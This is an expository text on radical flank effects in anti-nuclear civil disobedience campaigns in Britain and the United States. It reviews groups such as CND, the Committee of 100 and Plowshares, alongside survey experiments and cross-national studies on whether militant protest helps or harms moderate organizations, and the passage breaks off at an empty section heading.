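# Radical flank effects in anti-nuclear civil disobedience campaigns

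## Moderate and militant wings of the anti-nuclear movements

Anti-nuclear movements campaign against nuclear weapons and, in some countries, against nuclear power stations. In Britain and the United States, most of their supporters have kept to petitions, lobbying and legal marches. A much smaller number have sat down in roads, camped outside military bases or damaged missile parts with hammers. The question of radical flank effects is whether such lawbreaking helps or harms the campaigners who stay within the law.

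People inside the British movement disagreed early on about whether law-breaking helped it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the country's main legal anti-nuclear organization, until he left to lead a campaign of mass law-breaking. In *Civil disobedience*, Russell (1961) called CND's work valuable but warned that the press was getting used to it, and proposed to supplement it with actions that newspapers were sure to report. Canon John Collins, CND's chairman, said when he resigned in 1964 that anything the law-breakers had achieved had to be weighed against "the dissensions, the quarrels and the disruption of unity" that came with them. CND reprints the remark in its own history. Both men may have been right, since Russell was talking about press coverage and Collins about the state of the movement, and a militant group can improve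 its movement's press coverage while damaging its unity.

### Radical flanks and their effects

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in a 1975 study of the US women's liberation movement. She applied it to groups, such as lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals went beyond those of most other organizations in the movement. The National Organization for Women looked respectable by comparison, and Freeman argued that this gave it more bargaining power, according to Chenoweth and Schock in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the related term "radical flank effect", and in 1984 he published a study of how the income of moderate civil rights organizations changed as Black militancy grew.

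A radical flank is the part of a movement that is more extreme than its main body in tactics, demands or language. The moderate wing consists of the organizations in the same movement that keep to legal methods or more limited demands. A radical flank effect is positive when the flank's presence causes moderate organizations to gain support, money, members or access to officials, and negative when it causes them to lose any of these. For example, the effect is positive if a sit-down puts nuclear weapons on the front pages and more people join CND because of it, and negative if a trade union withdraws its support for CND out of disgust at the same sit-down.

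CND's membership rose quickly in its early years, with law-breakers active beside it throughout, but that does not show whether they helped it grow. The moderates' success can also produce the radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is taking more and more of the public's attention. It is possible that something like this happened with Russell's new campaign, which began in October 1960, the same month the Labour Party conference voted for CND's policy, although Russell himself complained that CND had stopped making news.

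These definitions also concern gains and losses for organizations, which are separate from support for the cause, meaning agreement with the policy demanded. A protest could persuade voters that Britain should give up the bomb and still lead members to leave CND. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The Radical Flank* and found that researchers have not agreed on whether flanks mostly help or mostly hurt. This is partly because researchers have looked at such different outcomes, from votes to media coverage to donations.

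Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, treats "radical" as a relative term that depends on how legitimate outside audiences think a group's aims, words and methods are. Those judgments change, which matters for movements that last for decades. CND's leaders opposed mass civil disobedience in 1960, but its annual conference voted in 1981 to support "considered non-violent direct action" and offered to organize some itself, according to *Thousands of arrests* by Michael Randle (2020), the first secretary of Russell's group. So a sit-down that put its participants on the radical flank in 1961 would have been a much weaker sign of radicalism twenty years later.

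### Tactics, demands and language

Chenoweth and Schock separate three ways a group can be radical. It can use more extreme methods, seek more extensive change, or speak in harsher terms and refuse to compromise. Radical flanks often do all three at once, which makes it hard to know which one an audience is reacting to. The anti-nuclear cases are useful partly because they don't all combine the three in the same way.

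For methods, Chenoweth and Schock use a coarse ranking: conventional politics, then nonviolent direct action, then violence. Nearly everything that anti-nuclear militants did falls into the middle category, so their cases call for a finer scale:

1. A legal march or rally, such as CND's Easter marches between London and the nuclear weapons research site at Aldermaston.
2. A sit-down in a public street or square, which the police can treat as obstruction.
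3. Trespass on a closed site, such as a missile base or the grounds of a power station.
4. Damage to property, which runs from cutting a fence to hammering on a warhead casing.
5. Violence against people.

The order reflects how far protesters intrude on their opponents, but it poorly predicts how the state will respond. Police made no arrests when several thousand people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence in February 1961. That September, by Randle's account, they arrested 1,300 people at Trafalgar Square for much the same physical act.

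Researchers disagree about how to classify property damage. Chenoweth and Schock call an act violent only if it harms or threatens people, so by their definition an activist who hammers on an empty missile casing is nonviolent. The political scientist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, writes of violent action "against property as well as persons". Simpson and colleagues give both property destruction and violence as examples of radical tactics. It therefore helps to check what the protesters did when a study reports an effect of "violent" or "radical" protest.

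Violence against people is almost absent from the anti-nuclear campaigns, so research on armed flanks has limited application to them. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. They found that a simultaneous armed struggle did not directly improve a campaign's odds of success, and some evidence that it harmed them indirectly because fewer people joined the unarmed campaign. But the "moderates" in that study already relied on strikes, boycotts and sit-ins, so Russell's group would have been classed with them for its methods.

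An armed flank gives a government an excuse to crack down on the whole movement, and bystanders tend to accept that excuse. A peaceful sit-down gives the government a weaker one. The British authorities probably enlarged the September 1961 sit-down by banning it and jailing the 89-year-old Russell. CND's history attributes part of the turnout of over 12,000 to anger at both. But repression can also shrink a movement that has no armed wing. The threat of long prison sentences kept people away from the next round of protests that December.

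Most of the militants practised civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and nonviolent law-breaking for a political or moral end, usually with acceptance of arrest. Russell distinguished between disobeying a law because it commands something wicked, as a conscientious objector does, and breaking a law one accepts in order to change some other law or policy, as a person does by sitting down in Whitehall and breaking the law of obstruction. He was interested in the second kind. In a statement that CND quotes, he said he had no view in principle for or against civil disobedience and regarded it as "a method of propaganda".

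Some activists wanted civil disobedience to do more than attract publicity, or to serve a different purpose. Direct action tries to obstruct or stop the thing opposed, as well as to persuade others to stop it, so a blockade of a missile base is direct action in a way that a sit-down in Trafalgar Square isn't. Moral witness is protest whose main purpose is to testify that something is wrong, whatever the political results. One demonstration could involve all of these motives. Randle recalls that some of Russell's colleagues hoped for ever larger sit-downs that would end in a mass uprising. These differences matter for radical flank effects because a group that seeks publicity has a reason to stop if it finds that it is hurting its allies, whereas a group that bears witness may not see that as a reason to stop.

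### The British movement, 1957 to 1968

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) launched at a public meeting in London in February 1958, amid widespread fear about fallout from weapons tests. It called for unilateral nuclear disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons without waiting for other countries. It also supported abolition worldwide. It used legal methods, and its main political hope was to win over the Labour Party.

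Britain's militant anti-nuclear wing formed before its moderate one. In April 1957 a few pacifists formed an emergency committee to send Harold Steele into the zone where Britain was about to test a hydrogen bomb. He never reached it, but the people who had gathered around the attempt became the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, and the same circle organised the first march to Aldermaston at Easter 1958. CND ran the later marches. The moderate wing's best-known tradition was therefore started by people who were prepared to go to prison, which suggests that a radical flank does not always break away from an established centre.

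After that first march, the Direct Action Committee chose to stay independent. It wanted Britain and every other country to give up nuclear war and nuclear weapons completely, according to Archives Hub's *Archives of the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War (1957-1961)*. It picketed and obstructed rocket bases and tried to persuade arms workers to strike. It also campaigned at a 1959 by-election under the slogan "No votes for the H-bomb", openly rejecting CND's Labour strategy. The committee was always small, and it disbanded in June 1961 while short of money.

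By then most of its leading activists were moving to the Committee of 100, which Russell and a young American, Ralph Schoenman, had started in October 1960. The plan was to use the Direct Action Committee's methods with CND's numbers. The Committee would not hold a sit-down unless at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. According to MayDay Rooms' *Committee of 100*, it put forward a hundred names, many of them famous, to discourage the police from picking out individuals. MayDay Rooms describes the Committee as a split from CND, while SNAC's *Committee of 100* presents it as the successor to the Direct Action Committee, and both descriptions seem fair.

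SNAC also notes that the Committee campaigned only for British unilateral disarmament and did not share the older group's Gandhian hope of a nonviolent society. Randle remembers a wider goal of worldwide resistance to the threat of nuclear war, but the Committee and CND agreed on the central demand. For most of its active life, the Committee therefore differed from CND mainly in tactics, which makes it the best British case for isolating the effect of law-breaking on a more moderate group.

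Much of its campaigning concerned Polaris, a nuclear missile that the US Navy launched from submarines. According to CND, the British government had agreed to let the Americans station those submarines at Holy Loch, about 30 miles from Glasgow. All three groups opposed the base. In March 1961 CND's annual conference reaffirmed its commitment to legal methods and also congratulated the other two groups, calling the different forms of protest "three techniques in a united attack on preparations for nuclear war".

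That phrase amounts to a theory of how a radical flank and a moderate wing might help each other. Freeman (1978) later argued similarly that movements do best when separate groups play separate roles, with one applying pressure and another conciliating, and when none of them has to answer for what the others do. The last condition was difficult for CND, which could decline to answer for the Committee of 100 but could not stop journalists and ministers from asking. A resolution about a "united attack" did not make the separation any clearer.

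The first wave faded after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Many campaigners turned to the Vietnam War. Some of the Committee's supporters had meanwhile moved towards other methods. One group, the "Spies for Peace", raided a government bunker and published what they found, but because they acted in secret, their raid falls outside the definition of civil disobedience. The Committee dissolved in 1968, while CND carried on as a much smaller organization.

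### Greenham Common and the US freeze campaign

The second wave began in 1979, when NATO governments decided to base new American missiles in Western Europe. Britain was to receive cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. Crews could drive them out of their base on lorries and launch them from the countryside. CND revived and, by its own account, gained thousands of new members every month.

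In September 1981 a march from Cardiff, made up mostly of women, arrived at Greenham Common in Berkshire, the first of the British cruise missile bases. The marchers set up a camp, which soon became women-only and lasted until 2000, long after a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had provided for the missiles' removal. Like CND, the Greenham women wanted cruise missiles out of Britain. They were independent of CND, although many of its members joined or supported them. They blockaded the base, cut its fence and went inside, but by this time law-breaking alone no longer set a group apart within the movement. The friction in CND came from the camp's exclusion of men. According to CND's own friendly account, written long afterwards, this opposition "largely melted away".

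American campaigners had tried an explicit division of labour in the first wave. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) handled conventional politics and the Committee for Non-violent Action handled protest outside it, which Meyer describes as a deliberate way to manage competition between them. The pairing of the 1980s was much looser. The nuclear freeze campaign was its moderate side, and grew from a proposal that the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg drafted in 1980. The proposal asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a joint, verified halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Neither country would have had to give up existing weapons, so this was a far milder demand than CND's.

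The militant wing included Plowshares, which radical Catholics began in the same year. The name comes from the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares, which the activists took fairly literally. They physically attacked missiles and related equipment, publicized their actions, and accepted arrest and often prison. Civilresistance.info's *Opposition to Nuclear Weapons up to 1990* calls this a new form of personal "witness". Plowshares was more radical than the freeze campaign in its tactics, demands and language, so any effect it had on the campaign's standing would be hard to attribute to one of these. It is also unclear how many Americans thought of the two as parts of one movement, and those who saw no connection had little reason to hold one group's conduct against the other.

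The Clamshell Alliance included both moderates and militants. New England activists formed it in 1976 to stop the construction of a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. It organized mass occupations of the site, and its members then fell out over whether to accept a legal rally in place of an occupation and whether cutting a fence counted as nonviolent. Both wings attended the same meetings and used the same name, which made it hard for the moderates to distance themselves from the militants and for outsiders to tell the two apart. Separate moderate groups also existed, including the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which fought the plant through licensing hearings and the courts.

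## How researchers measure a radical flank effect

A radical flank effect is a moderate group's outcome with a radical flank present minus the outcome it would have had without one. Researchers can often find or estimate the first outcome, but they can't observe the second. For example, observers could estimate how many people joined CND's Easter march in 1962, but nobody could count how many would have come if the Committee of 100 had never existed.

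Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing number. The obvious one is the same group before the flank appeared, but then the comparison mixes two things:

observed change = flank effect + change that would have happened anyway

In a before-and-after study, researchers assume that the last term is zero or that they can estimate it. They can also compare movements that had radical flanks with similar movements that didn't, but this works only if the two groups would otherwise have done about equally well. Experiments avoid both assumptions by randomly assigning who reads about a militant protest, as Dasch and colleagues did with made-up newspaper articles. But experiments of this kind measure readers' reactions and can't show whether a real organization gained money or members.

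### Outcomes that move apart

The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Researchers have looked at donations, membership, public support, access to officials and changes in policy, and a radical flank could easily improve one of these while making another worse. Haines includes both the reputations and the effectiveness of moderates in his definition, and an organization with a good reputation can still achieve very little.

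Chenoweth and Schock argue that earlier research often failed to distinguish short-term gains, such as funding, from a movement's final goals. They contrast Haines's finding that militancy brought money to the US civil rights movement with work by the political scientist Omar Wasow on thousands of US counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Wasow found that voters near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican, while nonviolent protest moved voters towards the Democrats. Both findings could be right, because the same riot might frighten a foundation into funding a moderate organization and a voter into supporting a candidate who promises law and order.

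People can also like a protest group less without supporting its cause less. *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, an article in Waging Nonviolence, reports on polling about the British climate group Just Stop Oil, which ran a campaign of disruptive protests in 2022. Support for the group fell to about 18 percent over three surveys, but support for the climate policies it favoured did not fall. The article's author runs Social Change Lab, which commissioned the polling. These figures concern the radical group itself, so they don't show whether moderate climate groups gained or lost.

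Suppose a country has a moderate disarmament group, the League, and militants then start blocking the road to a missile base. The table uses made-up numbers, per 1,000 adults, to show how much the outcomes can differ.

| | Before the militants appear | A year later, with militants | A year later, had there been no militants | Flank effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support disarmament | 300 | 360 | 400 | −40 |
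| Approve of the League | 150 | 260 | 200 | +60 |
| Belong to the League | 20 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

In this story, an international crisis during the year would have raised support for disarmament to 400 without the militants. The blockades put off 40 lukewarm supporters of disarmament. They also make the League look sensible to 60 people who already favoured disarmament but had thought the League too extreme. Five people who would have joined the League join the militants instead. So the League ends up better liked but smaller than it would have been, and disarmament has less support.

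A real pollster would have only the first two columns of numbers. Every row rises from the first column to the second, so the militants could cite the poll as proof that they had persuaded the country.

### Haines's study of donations

The best-known attempt to measure a radical flank effect is Haines's work on the money that seven US civil rights organizations received between 1952 and 1970. The fullest summary here comes from a review of his 1988 book, Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines arranged the seven from moderate to radical:

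1. The National Urban League
2. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP)
3. The Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. The Southern Regional Council
5. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organization
6. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC)

He then tracked their "exogenous income", meaning money from outside sources: individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, corporations, clubs and government. He reasoned that as militancy grew, outside money for the moderates should have fallen if militancy caused a white backlash and risen if it helped them.

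The moderates' outside income generally increased from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the income of SNCC and CORE declined. According to Waging Nonviolence, the growth in the early 1960s was roughly five to seven times the initial level, most of the money came from elite white groups, and the moderates received more of it than the radicals. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

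The sums were very uneven. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, charts the income data on a scale that runs to $16 million a year with the Urban League included and only $3.5 million without it. The Urban League therefore probably accounts for a large part of the moderates' gain. Haines counted government money as outside income, so some of the growth might reflect the expansion of federal social programmes in the 1960s, which had several causes besides Black militancy.

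The data also have large gaps. By Morgan's count, Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 percent of the income figures. Morgan also found it unclear why Haines chose these seven organizations. Haines's argument relies partly on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as the frightening alternative to the moderates, but neither group is among the seven.

Haines also drew on a second, smaller body of evidence, the civil rights and anti-poverty laws of 1964 and 1965. Congress passed them during a racial crisis, and they met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. But the Black Panther Party formed only in October 1966, so it can't have contributed to them. The laws may still have been a response to disruption, though much of the disruption before 1965 came from peaceful marches and sit-ins, including those led by King.

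The money has several other possible explanations. *Organizational Issues* summarizes a 1986 study by the sociologists Jenkins and Eckert, who combined funding records with newspaper reports of protests and found that outside money followed protest. Donors favoured moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and the money "channeled" the movement towards moderation. Funding fell after 1973, once disruption had declined. Some donors, however, knowingly gave to militant groups because they wanted to support them.

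This fits Haines's claim that disruption brought in money. But it raises doubts about whether the money helped, since a grant that steers an organization away from protest still counts as a gain in a study of income. Donors may also have been moved by the cause itself, for example by pictures of police attacking peaceful demonstrators, without comparing moderates with radicals.

Some of the moderates' gain may have been a transfer from radical groups. A donor who disliked SNCC's turn to Black Power could have stopped giving to SNCC and given to the NAACP instead. That would be a positive radical flank effect by the definition above, because SNCC's militancy would have made the NAACP richer, but the movement would have no more money than before. Transfers can't explain all of the moderates' gain, because the movement's total also grew. With only 19 years of data, many of them incomplete, it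 is hard to say how much each of these explanations contributed.

The early part of the series is probably the most relevant to the anti-nuclear campaigns, because the radicals of the early 1960s were mostly people who broke segregation rules without violence. On the Freedom Rides of 1961, for example, Black and white activists rode buses together through the South. By the late 1960s, donors were also reacting to riots and armed self-defence.

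### Armed flanks beside nonviolent campaigns

Haines studied only one movement, which might have been unusual. Comparing many movements avoids this problem. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that having more militant organizations working for the same interests did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Schock note that a later reanalysis by Jack Goldstone suggested that political circumstances mattered more than the groups' characteristics.

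Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 nonviolent campaigns from the NAVCO 1.1 dataset. For each campaign, they recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, either inside the movement or separately in the same country. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its whole stated aim.

Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, 22 succeeded, or 46 percent. Of the 58 without one, 35 succeeded, or 60 percent. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that flanks make no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 4. If the two sets of campaigns were otherwise alike, the figures are compatible with serious harm but with only a small average benefit. Chenoweth and Schock warn that the sample is too small for much confidence.

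Campaigns succeeded less often when the armed group came from inside the movement (41 percent) than when it was separate (53 percent). The apparent harm from internal flanks was weakly significant and disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

The pattern was clearer for participation. After adjusting for population, campaigns with armed flanks had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without. When Chenoweth and Schock held participation constant, the gap in the chance of success shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3, although neither figure was statistically significant and the second came from only 80 campaigns. These results are what one would expect if armed flanks harm campaigns by discouraging people from taking part, but also if small, struggling campaigns are more likely to develop armed flanks. Chenoweth and Schock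 call this second possibility perhaps their most troubling problem.

They tried to avoid this problem with four case studies in which the armed group either existed before the nonviolent campaign or appeared while participation was at its peak. The armed flank seemed harmful in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. In the Philippines in the 1980s the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994 the flank seemed slightly helpful. A general rule about armed flanks looks doubtful, since the effect seemed to differ between two periods of the same South African movement.

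Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used part of a later version of the dataset, NAVCO 2.0, which records campaigns year by year. Radical flanks were associated with more frequent and harsher repression, and with less mobilization after the repression, but they did not necessarily hold back a campaign's overall progress. Here too, the results differed by outcome, which suggests that a fall in turnout is a poor guide to whether a campaign is losing. As usual, the direction of causation is uncertain, since governments that are already repressive may drive some of their opponents to take up arms. The result also isn't fully independent of Chenoweth and Schock's, because the two datasets cover many of the same campaigns.

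An average can also hide opposing effects. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, argue that a government facing terrorism has reason to make concessions to moderates only if it believes they can keep their supporters from joining the terrorists. They tested this on 307 yearly observations of nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, and counted terrorism as systematic if there were "at least three attacks in a year".

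Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 percent of the years with terrorism and 36 percent of the years without it. Once the researchers controlled for campaign size, repression and other factors, the advantage appeared mainly in campaigns with a centralized, hierarchical leadership. They found no such pattern for riots or for NAVCO's general measure of violent flanks. The mechanism depends on fear of escalating violence, so it doesn't easily apply to anti-nuclear sit-down protests in Whitehall.

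Chenoweth (2023) reviewed this research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organized armed violence appears to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous.

NAVCO 1.1 also probably leaves out many nonviolent campaigns that failed, because a peaceful movement that achieves nothing attracts little attention abroad. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, studied how this affects the dataset's best-known finding, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In his simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn that finding.

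The omission also matters for flank effects, though Dworschak was not studying them. A failed peaceful campaign is presumably easier to overlook if no armed group was active alongside it. If so, the missing failures belong mostly among the campaigns without armed flanks, and the 60 percent success rate for that group is too high. About 18 such failures would erase the gap that Chenoweth and Schock found. That number may be plausible. Dworschak cites Fabrice Lehoucq's work, which identified eight missing nonviolent failures in South America alone, although Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

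A newer critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), goes further, finding that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to support civil resistance when they did not. This again concerns the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. It gives reason to be wary of the wider body of research, but it doesn't establish that armed flanks help.

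### Confounders in the anti-nuclear cases

A confounder is a factor that affects both the radical flank and the moderate group's success, creating a misleading correlation between them. The anti-nuclear cases have many confounders, and there are too few comparable campaigns to average them out.

International crises are the most obvious confounder. In the five weeks before the Committee of 100's big sit-down of September 1961, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union resumed testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Fear of war could have sent some people to the sit-down in Trafalgar Square and others to CND, so both wings grew without either helping the other. NATO's 1979 missile decision could have done the same for CND and the Greenham camp. The reverse happens when tension eases. Both wings shrank after the test ban treaty of 1963, and it would be a mistake to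 blame the Committee for all of CND's decline.

Party politics causes a similar problem. The Labour Party conference reversed its vote for unilateral disarmament in October 1961, about two weeks after the Committee of 100's sit-down in Trafalgar Square. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had spent the previous year working to overturn the vote and might well have succeeded without the sit-down, so the timing alone doesn't show that the protest hurt the cause.

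Flanks can also form because the moderates are already failing. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* that repeated failure drives some people out of protest and makes radical methods more acceptable. Belgioioso and colleagues likewise expect factions to become more willing to use terrorism when a peaceful campaign stays small or drags on. In such cases, a decline that began before the flank formed will look as if the flank caused it.

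Researchers can err in the same direction when a flank forms at the height of the moderates' success, because a group at its peak has more room to decline than to grow. The Committee of 100, for example, appeared just after CND had won the Labour vote. If a flank forms while the moderates are still growing, researchers may credit it with growth that was already under way.

Radical flank effects are also hard to measure in the British movement because its militants were organizing before CND existed. A before-and-after study of CND therefore has no period without a radical flank to use as a baseline, though it can still compare a small flank with a larger one, or one kind of militant with another.

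Researchers can reduce some of these problems by looking at short periods. If polls are taken just before and just after a sit-down, there is less time for a crisis or a party conference to affect opinion. Letters and minutes can also give direct evidence of motives, such as when a trade union tells CND why it is withdrawing its support. But a union that had already decided to leave might have used the sit-downs as an excuse.

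## How militant protest changes public views of moderate groups

Most people learn about protests from the news. Psychologists have proposed two opposite ways a report about militants could change what people think of a moderate group in the same movement. One is contrast, in which the militants make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. The other is assimilation, in which people treat the movement as a single group and blame all of it for what the militants did.

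### Comparison and association

Suppose that someone with no strong opinion of CND reads about a sit-down by the Committee of 100. Simpson and colleagues describe a comparison route that would work roughly like this:

1. The reader dislikes the sit-down and starts to use it as a standard for extreme anti-nuclear protest.
2. CND's legal marches now seem milder than they did before, although CND has changed nothing.
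3. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so the reader feels more in common with CND.
4. Because of that, the reader becomes more willing to support CND.

Association also begins with the reader's dislike of the sit-down. The reader assumes it shows what anti-nuclear campaigners in general are like, so CND seems more extreme, the reader feels less in common with it, and support for it falls. The Committee becomes less popular by either route, so researchers can tell the two apart only by asking about CND.

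Both routes can operate in the same person, in which case a survey measures only the net result. Beliefs about other people's opinions may matter too. A reader who assumes that everyone else disapproves of the sit-down may also assume that they prefer CND, and may then feel more comfortable supporting it.

Whether militant protest makes moderates look better by comparison or worse by association probably depends on how clearly people distinguish the groups. Simpson and colleagues expect the comparison effect to be stronger when moderates publicly separate themselves from the militants, and to weaken or possibly reverse when opponents persuade the public that the groups are really one. Timing may also matter, because people who hear about both groups together can easily compare them, while people who hear about the moderates weeks later may remember only that similar campaigners caused trouble.

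### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues tested these ideas in two online experiments with American participants, 1,116 in one about animal rights and 1,656 in one about climate change. Everyone read about two groups. One was always the same mild organization, which held peaceful demonstrations. The researchers varied the other group's tactics and demands independently, making each either moderate or radical, for four versions in all.

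The radical tactics were much more extreme than a sit-down. In the animal rights experiment, activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate versions of these groups held marches and teach-ins.

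Radical tactics raised support for the mild organization from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics were compared with one who had not, the first would rate the mild organization higher about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the tactics made no difference.

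Participants in the climate experiment also became more willing to sign the mild organization's petition or attend its events, by about 4 points out of 100. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment, and the effects were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. But the tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell by 0.95 points, about four times the mild organization's gain.

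Radical demands did little to help the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made participants identify with the group somewhat more but had no clear effect on support for it. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured about the group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders treat actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

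Another possible reason is that the experiments varied tactics more strongly than demands. Participants in the climate experiment rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the gap for demands was only 26 points. Still, the radical demands were strong enough to affect opinion. In the animal rights experiment, the demand to end all use of animal products reduced support for the group that made it by 1.93 points, about twice as much as its radical tactics did, yet it did little to increase support for the moderate group.

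Many real radical flanks have radical demands as well as radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate organization by 0.42 points when the other group's demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 when its demands were also radical. The climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with gains of 5.1 and 2.6 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. If they are real, a group such as the Committee of 100, which differed from CND mainly in tactics, would help its moderate counterpart more than a group such as Plowshares would.

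Simpson and colleagues point out that their design probably encouraged participants to compare the two groups, since they read about them in quick succession and no hostile politician or newspaper lumped them together. In the climate experiment, they also found some sign that participants associated the mild organization with the radical one. After they accounted for participants' beliefs about what other people supported, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the mild organization was negative. That result is only suggestive, because people may assume that others share their own opinions.

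### Two further experiments, in Britain and the United States

Dasch and colleagues ran their experiments before Simpson's team published, so neither team was following the other's results. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger and a smaller protest group. The article presented both as peaceful, both as violent, or the larger as peaceful and the smaller as violent. The researchers described the peaceful larger group in identical words whether the smaller group was peaceful or violent, so any difference in support for the larger group had to come from the smaller one. They tested the violent smaller group in the same way, pairing it with a peaceful or a violent larger group.

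The 485 British participants read about a university that had cut the sustainable food at its catered events. The violent group harassed people who weren't interested in its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Presenting this group alongside the peaceful one raised support for the peaceful group from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, or by 0.50 standard deviations. The violent group received slightly less support when presented with a peaceful group than with another violent one, but the difference was not significant.

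The 455 American participants read about a local campaign to ban fracking, in which a violent group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The results were almost the reverse. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant, while support for the violent group fell by 0.54 when it was contrasted with a peaceful one. Participants who sympathized with the environmental cause became more supportive of the peaceful group, and unsympathetic participants did not. But the difference between them was not significant, so this is weak evidence that only sympathizers respond.

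Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because the American article said the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no such history. A shared past might make it harder for readers to see the groups as separate. But the experiments also differed in country, issue and type of violence, and the British participants already thought so little of the violent group that their support for it could not fall as far.

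The American result is not statistically significant, but it is closer to Simpson's results than that suggests. An experiment with about 150 people reading each version of the article would miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations more than 75% of the time. The British result is the outlier, at more than three times the size of either of Simpson's.

The two teams disagree more about how the effect works. In Simpson's experiments, the mild organization seemed less radical beside a militant one, as it must if the effect works by comparison. Dasch's American participants rated the peaceful group about equally extreme whether or not the other group was violent. The British participants rated it slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, yet they also identified with it and supported it more. They may have preferred it to the violent group without coming to see it as more moderate.

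When Dasch and colleagues adjusted for participants' opinion of the other group, the peaceful group gained and the violent group lost in both experiments. This adjustment is unreliable because the violence had itself changed that opinion, and controlling for something the treatment changed can exaggerate the contrast.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans but left out the version with two violent groups. Participants recognized the violent group as radical, but its presence had almost no effect on support for the peaceful one (0.03 standard deviations). Kane's participants were less conservative than those in the original experiment, and many gave incomplete answers to questions about what they had read. Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect as large as the original, so the experiment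 had little chance of finding a small one.

The table shows the change in support for the moderate group in each experiment. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published averages and sample sizes.

| Experiment | Effect in standard deviations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
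| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, United States | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

Kane's result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50 but quite compatible with one of 0.14. Based on these five experiments alone, a small gain for moderates is a reasonable guess.

A much larger French experiment counts against that guess. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants outside the control group read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and the more extreme the action, the larger the losses.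 The experiment found no evidence that a more moderate climate group gained by comparison with the militants, though the preprint doesn't report that it lost support either. Because the sample was so large, this result deserves more weight than a student replication.

### When the public blames the whole movement

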